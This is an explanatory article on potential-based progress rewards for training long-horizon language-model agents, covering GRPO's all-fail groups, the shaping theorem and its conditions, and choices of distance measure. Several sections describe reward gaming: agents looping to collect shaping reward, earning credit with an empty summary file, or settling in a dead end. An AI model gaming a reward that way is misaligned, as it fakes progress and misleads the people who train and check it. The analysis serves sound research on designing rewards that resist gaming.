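# Progress rewards for long-horizon agents: paying for reduced distance to the goal, and how agents game the measure

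## Why long tasks need rewards before the end

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A progress reward is a score given during a task, whenever an action brings the task measurably closer to its goal. More often, the program receives a single reward at the end, and only if it succeeds. Researchers now use progress rewards to train agents built on language models, which run one command after another to complete long jobs such as repairing software or cleaning up a database.

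At any moment the task is in some *state*. For a database job, the state is the files on disk and their contents. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and this repeats until the agent submits its work or runs out of its budget. In the general theory of language models, an action is a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. For agents, a more convenient unit is the *turn*, which is one message or command from the model together with whatever the environment returns. The agent rarely sees the full state, so it chooses each action based on the history of outputs from its commands. The rule it uses to choose is the *policy*. In these agents the policy is the language model itself, and training changes it by updating the model's weights. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the start state to submission or cut-off.

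A *reward* is a number attached to a step. The *return* of a rollout adds the rewards up:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is at most 1 and shrinks a reward for each step of delay. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Discounting matters a good deal over long tasks. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters took 83.7 turns on average on a software-repair task. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 84 steps later is worth 0.43 at the start. Language model training commonly sets γ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The return is then the plain sum of the rewards, which stays finite because a rollout has a finite length.

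### One number for a whole attempt

Most current training uses an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the finished work passes a check and 0 if it does not. A program called the *verifier* performs the check, for example by running a test suite on repaired code. This has an advantage over asking a second model to grade the work, because training against a learned grader often ends in *gaming* (also called reward hacking), in which the agent raises its score by behaviour that does not serve the real objective. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for mathematical reasoning, uses final accuracy as its reward for this reason.

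A pass/fail reward at the end of an attempt provides little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the maximum at one bit per attempt, even if the attempt runs to a million tokens. An attempt yields a full bit on average only when the agent succeeds half the time. When the agent usually fails, another failure adds little information, so the expected amount falls to about 0.29 bits at a 5% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

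These bit counts are weak evidence, though. According to the same essay, they are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more valuable than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the fact that reinforcement learning on language models keeps succeeding despite such estimates. The stronger case against relying on outcome rewards alone comes from the training algorithm.

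### Groups in which every rollout fails

A score of 1 means little until one knows what score to expect. Older methods train a second network, a value model, to predict it. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of G rollouts of the same task and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each rollout i, with reward Rᵢ, gets an *advantage*

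Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then raises the probability of actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions in rollouts with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the standard form, every action in a rollout has the same advantage.

In a group of eight rollouts with a single success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy does not change, and the agent learns nothing from the computing time used on eight long attempts. If all eight succeed, the advantages are also zero, but the agent has little left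 to learn from that task.

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the share of all-fail groups is (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 72% |

The lower rows are realistic for long tasks. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 long computing tasks and gave an untrained 27-billion-parameter model one attempt at each. It fully solved 3.2% of them. If every task had that success rate, 77% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The true share must be at least as high, because success rates vary between tasks, and a task below the average rate raises the share more than a task equally far above it lowers it.

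Longer tasks have a lower p. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of H steps. The policy takes the right action at each step with probability ε and has no steps to spare, so a rollout succeeds with probability ε^H. At ε = 0.9, that is 35% for ten steps, 0.5% for fifty, and about one in 7,000 for eighty-four. Real agents can usually retry a failed command, so their success rates should be higher, but the exponential decline is still the right thing to worry about. A group in which every rollout fails leaves the policy unchanged, so the next group on that task has the same odds unless the agent improves by learning from other tasks. Methods that use a value model also get little signal, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a value model trained on near-constant returns predicts them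 well and leaves advantages close to zero.

Groups with some successes lose information too. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all the other alarms. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. Another moves the alarm but switches off only one of the two others. Both score 0, so they get the same negative advantage when other attempts in the group succeed. Within the better attempt, the turn that moved the alarm gets no more credit than a turn that looked something up.

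### Remedies that leave the reward alone

The reward does not necessarily have to change. *DAPO* keeps sampling and discards every group whose results are all right or all wrong, until each training batch is full of usable groups. Adding this step raised its model's score from 42 to 50 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. But *DAPO* was mainly addressing groups on problems the model had already mastered, and little is lost by discarding those. On long tasks, the filter removes the tasks that the agent most needs to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that combining a fixed group size with filtering biases training toward problems of medium difficulty.

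A more direct answer is to sample more rollouts per task. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that the apparent ceiling on outcome-only training comes largely from groups that are too small. At a success rate of p = 0.05, increasing the group size from eight rollouts to thirty-two raises the share of groups containing both a success and a failure from 34% to 81%. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model using large groups, outcome rewards alone and some measures to keep training stable. It scored 86.9% on the standard test of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday applications over dozens of turns. This is good evidence that a long task does not always need a progress reward.

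If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group needs roughly ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − p) rollouts to have a chance τ of at least one success. For τ = 0.8, this is about 32 rollouts at p = 0.05, 160 at p = 0.01 and 1,600 at p = 0.001. If p is zero, no group size is enough. At 84 turns per rollout, a group of 160 takes more than 13,000 turns of interaction for an 80% chance that one task provides any learning signal in one update. Pu and colleagues calculate that a lone success among n rollouts gets an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 12.6 for a group of 160, so that rollout's actions dominate the group's contribution to the update whether or not they were sensible.

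A stronger model can also help the agent learn from failed rollouts. Hou and colleagues have the stronger model write a short corrective passage at some point in a failed rollout, then let the agent in training continue from there. With this method, the agent learned to solve 18.9% of the software tasks it had failed at first, compared with 8.1% under plain GRPO. The method requires a stronger model and an environment that can resume from the middle of a rollout.

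To learn from groups in which every rollout fails, Yang, Cai and colleagues give higher advantages to the rollouts that reached new observations at a higher rate. Novelty is easy to measure, but they acknowledge that it is not the same as nearness to the goal, since an agent can visit many rooms and end in the wrong one holding the wrong object. When they resumed failed rollouts from their stopping points, those with higher novelty scores did only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

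### Paying for distance covered

A progress reward pays for nearness directly. Let d(s) be the distance from state s to the goal, in whatever unit suits the task, and d₀ the distance at the start. Define the *potential* of a state as

Φ(s) = 1 − d(s)/d₀.

The potential is 0 at the start and 1 at the goal. The progress reward for a step is the change that the step caused:

progress reward = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state).

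The progress reward for a step is the fraction of the original distance that the step covered. It is negative when the step increases the measured distance d and zero when the step leaves d unchanged. Training usually multiplies this reward by a weight λ, which sets how much progress counts relative to success, and adds the result to the outcome reward.

Suppose an agent has to rebuild a sales database from damaged files in four stages, which must be done in order: load the files, remove the duplicate records, link each sale to a customer, and write the summary. Let d be the number of stages left. Then d₀ = 4, and Φ takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Here are two rollouts of six turns, with λ = 1 for now. Rollout A finishes the job. Rollout B starts slowly, removes the duplicates at turn 3, restores them by accident at turn 4, removes them again at turn 5, and then submits with the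 last two stages undone.

| Turn | A: Φ after the turn | A: outcome reward | A: progress reward | B: Φ after the turn | B: outcome reward | B: progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
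| 6 (submits) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1.00 | | 0 | 0.50 |

Under the outcome reward, rollout B scores the same as one in which the agent submitted immediately. Under the progress reward, it receives 0.5, and the mistake at turn 4 lowers the reward at that turn. The agent gains nothing by breaking a stage and fixing it, since the loss from breaking it cancels the repeated gain. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so a rollout's progress rewards add up to its last potential minus its first. At λ = 0.25, the weight that Hu and colleagues use, A's full return is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and B's is 0.125.

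Suppose eight failed rollouts of this task end with potentials of 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The outcome reward is zero for all eight, so it produces no update. Scoring them by progress instead gives the rollout that completed three stages an advantage of 1.81 and the two that completed none −1.29 each. Hu and colleagues tested this on real rollouts, sampling 24 groups of eight on a warehouse-building task, half from an untrained model and half from one they had trained. All 192 rollouts earned an outcome reward of zero, so GRPO would have had nothing to learn from in any group. When the rollouts were scored by potential, every group contained differences that could be used for training.

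Those differences are only as good as the potential, Φ. In a group with no successes, Φ alone determines which failed attempts training reinforces. If the program that computes Φ counts the fourth stage as done once a summary file exists, an agent can collect the last 0.25 with an empty file. Even if the stages are counted accurately, Pu and colleagues object that partial credit may reward steps that take the rollout in the wrong direction, and they prefer a reward for complete success because it leaves no proxy to drift toward. Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what the designer wants the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it, and four stages in a fixed order come close to specifying how. However, a 1999 theorem shows that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged, under conditions that many current systems do not meet. When does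 rewarding progress still train the agent to finish the real task?

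## Why paying for changes in a potential preserves the best policy

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward during the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

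The database agent from the four-stage example could do the same. Suppose it earns 0.25 for each stage it completes and loses nothing when it undoes one. It can then remove the duplicate records, restore them, and remove them again. It would earn 12.5 from fifty such pairs of turns, but only 2 from finishing all four stages: 1 in progress rewards and 1 for the outcome. Reducing the weight on progress does not solve the problem. At λ = 0.25, looping still earns more than finishing immediately if it continues for more than 20 pairs of turns. With γ = 1, an agent that loops and then finishes earns more than one that finishes directly, however small the weight.

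More training does not help either. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle problem on a 20 by 20 grid, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. They gave the agent a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Its performance got worse as training went on, because it learned to loop instead of going to the goal. At their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left for ever is worth about 50 and the direct route to the goal about 32, so the agent was correctly optimising the reward it was given, but that reward was the wrong one.

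Rewarding an agent for the change in a potential removes its incentive to loop, because a loop of any length ends at the potential where it began, so its rewards add up to zero.

### The theorem and its proof

Researchers call extra rewards that guide learning *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when shaping is safe. Let R be the base reward, which defines the task; for the database agent, it is the outcome reward. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. For each step from a state s to a state s′, add the shaping reward

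F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A policy is then optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. With γ = 1, F is the progress reward defined earlier. The weight λ does not affect this result, because λΦ is also a potential.

The proof is mostly addition. Take a rollout of three steps, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

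The quantity γΦ(s₁) enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives in s₁ and with a minus sign when it leaves. The same goes for γ²Φ(s₂), so only the two ends survive. For a rollout of n steps,

return with shaping = return without shaping + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, the factor γⁿ shrinks the last state's term to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task ends, the designer has to set the last state's potential to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on where the rollout started.

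Now average over all the rollouts that a policy π might produce from a state s. The average return is the policy's *value*, Vπ(s). With a prime to mark the shaped task,

V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers every policy's value from a state s by the same amount, the potential of s, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If two policies are worth 0.6 and 0.4 from a state with potential 0.5, they are worth 0.1 and −0.1 after shaping, still 0.2 apart. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, points out that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that is 0.01 worse than the best one is still 0.01 worse after shaping. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

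The same shift applies to single actions. The *Q-value* Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action in each state remains the best.

Ng and colleagues' own proof, as Klassen sets it out, gets there through the Bellman equation, which ties the Q-values of an optimal policy to those one step later:

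Qopt(s, a) = E[R + γ max Qopt(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. This gives

Qopt(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Qopt(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Qopt − Φ in place of the Q-values. The two tasks therefore have the same best actions in every state, including those a good agent would never visit.

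### Rewards that do not have this form

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a potential-based reward preserves the best policy. Any other change may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

Harutyunyan and colleagues note that this half of the theorem assumes no knowledge of the environment's dynamics, meaning which actions lead to which states. A shaping reward of any other form misleads the agent in some environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. If no action in the database job could undo a completed stage, rewarding progress without penalising retreat would be safe, because the reward would always equal the change in potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward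 changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

A reward that isn't potential-based may therefore still preserve the best policy, but whether it does depends on facts about the environment. Those facts are hard to establish when the agent has a command line, because it can undo nearly anything it does.

### Scoring a state that the agent cannot see

The original theorem concerns Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the state and the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A language model agent sees only the outputs of its commands, while the program that computes Φ may read files the agent has never opened.

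The guarantee still holds because the cancellation happens within each rollout. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the sum above for a single sequence of states and actions, and the algebra does not require the agent to have seen those states. Suppose the agent has a history of outputs that is compatible with several true states. Whatever command it chooses next, its remaining shaped return equals its remaining ordinary return minus the potential of its current state, which it can no longer change. Averaged over the possible states, this deduction is the same for every command, so the best command after each history stays the best.

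A language model can represent only some of the possible policies, but shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy the model can represent remains the best. The exception is when the agent can read its progress reward during the rollout. The reward is then an extra observation, which allows policies that were not available in the original task. For instance, the agent might try edits at random and keep the ones that raise its score.

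### What the guarantee requires

F must use the same discount factor that training uses to compute returns. Otherwise the intermediate potentials do not fully cancel, and each visited state leaves a remainder that depends on the route. If γ = 1, the task must also be certain to end, as Klassen's slides specify. A limit on the number of turns guarantees this.

The potential of the last state must be zero, a requirement designers easily miss. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first earns a base reward of 0, and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. But suppose the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the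 last shaping reward to zero instead, which Grześ had proposed in earlier work, does not fix this, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier.

The rule also covers rollouts that stop because the budget has run out. The state where such a rollout stops counts as terminal for that rollout, so its potential must be zero, though the same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that pass through it. With γ = 1, the terminal potential can be any constant, as long as it is the same for successes, failures and cut-offs.

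In the database example, the rule means that the agent loses its accumulated potential at the end. Rollout A reaches a potential of 1 in five turns, and its last turn then has a progress reward of −1. Rollout B stops at 0.5, so its last turn has a progress reward of −0.5. The progress rewards add up to zero in both cases, leaving returns of 1 and 0, the same as under the outcome reward alone. In the earlier table, the final potential was not subtracted, so B received 0.5 for a failed attempt. The guarantee does not cover that partial credit.

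The terminal rule also means that adding a constant bonus to every step can change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). This is harmless in a task that never ends. If the task does end, the terminal potential must be zero, so the last step would need an extra reward of c/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving c on every step forever. Designers who add a small bonus or penalty per turn usually leave out this final reward, which gives the agent a reason to prolong the rollout to collect more bonuses or cut it short to avoid penalties.

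Finally, the base reward has to be right, because shaping preserves whatever that reward makes optimal. If the verifier accepts an empty summary file as a finished database, producing the empty file can be optimal with or without a progress reward.

None of the conditions require Φ to be accurate. An inaccurate Φ makes learning harder, but the optimal policies stay the same even if Φ is highest at the start and lowest at the goal. If the stage counter credits an empty summary file but the verifier rejects it, the agent gains 0.25 for the file and loses that 0.25 when the rollout ends.

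### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve Φ while training is under way, for example because a model learns it from the agent's own rollouts. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The sum still cancels, because the number that the agent gains on entering a state is the number it gives up on leaving. In code, this means storing the potential at arrival and not recomputing it at departure with a newer version of Φ. Rescoring the whole rollout with a single version also works.

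An agent can settle on a policy even if the potential keeps changing, although researchers had assumed that the potential must settle first. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, they drew a new random potential for that square between 0 and 50. In another version, they drew it between 0 and the square's distance from the goal, so squares far from the goal tended to score higher. Neither potential ever stabilised, but over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the agents learned the 41-step route. They took longer than an agent without shaping, as one would expect from a potential that carries no useful information.

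The guarantee for potentials that vary over time does not cover potentials that also depend on the action. Such a potential shifts each action's value by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state and can change which one looks best. If the potential is fixed, an agent can correct for the shift by adding Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning the potential during training, starting from zero, and argued that the zero start made the correction unnecessary. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this was wrong because the correction must use the current potential, not the initial one. On a four-square grid, with advice that pointed away from the goal, the uncorrected agent failed to settle on the best route even when they increased its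 exploration. The corrected agent found the best route but learned more slowly than an unshaped agent, even when the advice was good.

### How a potential affects learning

Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that its effect on Q-learning is exactly the same as changing the initial Q-values. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step with reward r, it moves the entry for (s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

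Compare two learners. One starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping, but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Let D(s, a) be the total change in an entry since the start, and suppose that it has been the same for both learners so far. On the next step, the shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a).

The unshaped learner's error contains the same two potentials, because they are part of its starting table, and the two learners' errors are identical. Given the same experiences, their tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values, as nearly all the usual rules do, will choose each action with the same probability in both learners.

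A fixed potential is thus an initial guess about how good each state is. Experience eventually corrects a bad guess, but the correction can take a long time. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may need a time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal at all. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial. (The equivalence fails for potentials that change over time, as Devlin and Kudenko showed, because a starting table cannot contain later changes.)

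The ideal potential Φ is the value of each state under an optimal policy. The shaped reward then averages zero for the best action in each state and is negative for every other action, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Learning can still fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent this potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. The agent learned the route quickly when they started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the initial values are too high, every action turns out worse than the agent expected, so it has to try them all. If they are too low, the first action it tries looks good even if it is a poor one.

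Müller and Kudenko also derive a limit on the size of the potential. With a terminal potential of zero, the total reward for the step into the goal is the goal's reward minus the potential of the state before it. In the database job, the reward for submitting the finished work is therefore 1 − λ. This is 0.75 at λ = 0.25 but −1 at λ = 2, so submission looks like a punishment to an agent that has not yet learned how rewards add up over the whole rollout. The optimal policy is still to finish and submit, but early in training the agent may learn to avoid submitting.

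Language model training with GRPO keeps no Q-values for the potential to initialise. It uses advantages instead, and the exact advantage of an action is Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both terms, so the advantage and the direction of an exact policy update stay the same, as Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. A progress reward that satisfies the theorem can therefore help such training only by improving advantage estimates made from a limited number of rollouts, and how much it helps has to be measured by experiment.

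### What real training runs have found

Many early successes with potential-based shaping came from small problems such as grids and pole-balancing, where it often greatly sped up learning. Jeon and colleagues tested it on a harder problem, teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run. They used three common shaping terms, for upright posture, body height and joint position, in two ways. The direct version rewarded the robot at every step for being in a good posture, while the potential-based version rewarded it for improving its posture. A third set of runs had no shaping terms.

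All three sets reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, and the potential-based version was only marginally faster. It was more consistent, with a variance of 0.95 across ten training runs, compared with 1.91 for the direct version and 2.03 without shaping. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, the potential-based runs changed little, whereas large direct weights made the robot sacrifice running for posture. The direct height reward held the body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.60 metres the designers had specified, while the same term in potential form let it settle at 0.639 metres.

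We would expect this if potential-based rewards guide learning without redefining the task, but it is not a clean test of the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the correct discount in the shaping term, so they set γ to 1 in that term and kept it at 0.99 elsewhere. They accepted losing strict invariance in return for faster and more stable training.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tests the claim that Φ need not be accurate. Small vision-language models compared pairs of camera images of a simulated robot arm and judged which was closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko trained a network on these judgements to supply the potential. They set the terminal potential to zero and capped all other potentials at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. They did five runs of each of seven tasks, including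 pressing a button and opening a microwave.

The judgements were poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75%, when always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. The potential still sped up learning in all five tasks where accuracy was above that baseline, and it helped slightly in the other two. Without the potential, many runs never reached the goal by chance and scored zero throughout training, even though their reward had exactly the right optimum.

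Müller and Kudenko also tried an existing method that adds the learned score directly to the task's reward, without taking differences. It did about as well as the potential in two of the five tasks and interfered with learning in the other three. Accuracy does not explain the difference. The direct reward worked for opening a window, where 55% of the judgements were right, but failed for turning on a burner, where 70% were right. The damage from a direct reward depends on which states the model overrates, which average accuracy does not measure.

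To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. In 20 runs per setting on a door-opening task, the agent learned faster when the answers were more accurate, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards. When most answers were wrong, it did worse at first than an agent without shaping. But even with every answer wrong, it eventually learned the task and overtook the unshaped agent. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping rewards made the agent explore more, even when they pushed it in the wrong direction.

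That last result probably does not carry over to long tasks. A robot arm in a small workspace can bump into a door handle by accident, after which the base reward can start to correct a bad potential. An agent that has to get dozens of steps right can't rely on such an accident, so a misleading potential could use up its entire training budget before the agent earns a single outcome reward.

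## Choosing and normalising a distance to the goal

If the designer sets the terminal potential to zero, any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so the choice comes down to which one guides learning best. The ideal, as noted earlier, is the value of each state under an optimal policy. When the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the environment is deterministic, a state n steps from the goal has the value γⁿ⁻¹. The ideal distance d is therefore the number of steps a good agent would still need, or their total cost if some steps cost more than others. (With γ = 1, the value is 1 wherever a good agent can still finish, which gives no guidance, so d itself has to do the job.)

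Designers rarely know the true distance to the goal. For the database job, it would be the fewest commands needed to finish the database from any state of the files, including states the agent might create by mistake. A designer who could compute that would have little need to train an agent. Designers therefore use substitutes that a program can compute. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals.

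### Straight lines and walls

In navigation, the straight-line distance from the agent to the goal is the easiest measure to compute, because it needs only two sets of coordinates, but it ignores obstacles. Suppose an agent on a grid starts six squares west of its goal. A corridor leads straight towards the goal but ends at a wall after three squares. The only open route goes four squares north, six east and four south, a total of 14 steps. The table gives Φ = 1 − d/d₀ for both distances, with d₀ = 6 for the straight line and d₀ = 14 for the open route.

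| Position | Straight line | Φ from straight line | Path length | Φ from path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| End of the dead end | 3 | 0.50 | 17 | −0.21 |
| Open route, after 4 steps | 7.2 | −0.20 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Open route, after 7 steps | 5 | 0.17 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Open route, after 10 steps | 4 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each step into the dead-end corridor raises the straight-line potential by 0.17 and lowers the path potential by 0.07. The agent reaches a straight-line potential of 0.5 after three steps into the corridor, but only after 11 of the 14 steps on the open route.

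Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two distances in training. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with one gap, and could see only nearby squares. Both potentials had the form the theorem requires and were relative to the starting distance, so they differed only in the distance measure. Agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line potential or no shaping. The area under the learning curve was 0.27 to 0.39 higher, although the weakest of these comparisons only just reached statistical significance. The straight-line potential did no better than no shaping.

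Even a good distance is not always enough. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar replaced the lava with a wall and gave the agents a smaller view, some runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

### Measuring the path

Path length needs a map. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, had one because they built the environment, a 3D city for tasks based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to walk to destinations about 90 to 130 metres away. To measure the remaining distance, they lay a grid of one-metre squares over the city and run A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, with checks for obstacles and differences in height. Each rollout receives a single reward at its end:

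R = S + 0.3 (1 − S) P − 0.1 (if the rollout took more than 100 rounds)

P = 1 − d_T/d₀, clipped to the range 0 to 1

S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and d_T is the walkable distance left at the end. A failed rollout that covers 75 of 100 metres within 100 rounds earns 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Failed rollouts earn at most 0.3, and successful ones earn at least 0.9. If no path leads from the final position to the goal, P is 0, however close the goal looks. But if the path search itself breaks down, Chen and colleagues treat the measurement as invalid rather than as zero progress.

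Training raised the model's success rate on new walking tasks from 54.2% to 72.9%. The baseline is the untrained model, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from the distance term.

A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such map. In *ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated drone builds one from its depth camera as it flies, and a program computes the path length on that map, treating unseen areas as open. A dead end looks like a short route until the camera sees the wall at the end. The computed distance then jumps, and the step that revealed the wall is penalised. Flying in and out again earns nothing overall, because the program computes the potential before each step on the old map and the potential after it on the new one. Devlin and Kudenko proved this rule for changing potentials safe. *ScanDreamer* departs from it slightly by capping the reward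 for a single step but not the penalty. In 28% of the training scenes, the shortest path was more than twice as long as the straight line.

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) points out that the map is needed only during training, since a trained agent no longer needs its reward. That study used the change in shortest-path distance as a reward term for indoor navigation, and the agent failed completely without it. Planning one path and measuring distance along it takes less computation. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) does this for cluttered spaces, but its distance is infinite outside a fixed radius around the planned path, so an agent that strays that far gets no guidance back to the path.

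Even an exact path length can be the wrong measure of distance to the goal. If the aim is to arrive quickly, the right measure is the time remaining, and the shortest route may not be the fastest. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) warns that an agent with a shortest-path reward may never learn a longer but faster route. Its remedy is to keep the shortest-path term early in training, when the agent rarely reaches the goal, and to remove it later.

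Metres can also differ in difficulty. Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fiatlux*, created a simulated task in which a humanoid robot replaces a light bulb that it can reach only from a ladder. Four straight-line distances track its progress, including the one from the fresh bulb to the socket. For three of them, the potential is

Φ = (d₀ − d)/d₀, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

If the fresh bulb starts five metres from the socket, carrying it to within one metre brings Φ to 0.8, and the last centimetre adds only 0.002. But the robot may have to climb the ladder to cover that last metre, and it must then place the bulb to within a few millimetres, which Bushuyeu and colleagues rate as the hardest of the task's twelve parts. They partly compensate by adding a bonus reward once the bulb is in.

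### Misleading guidance and gaming

In the wall example with the terminal potential set to zero, the straight-line distance is a misleading guide. The agent gains 0.5λ by walking into the dead end and loses it again by walking out or by stopping there. It may waste much of its training in the corridor, but reaching the goal is still the best policy.

Many designers keep the final potential instead, so that failed rollouts get different scores. An agent that stops in the dead end then keeps 0.5λ, while one that stops after ten steps on the open route keeps 0.33λ. The reward now favours the wrong result, and an agent can game it by learning to go to the dead end and stay there.

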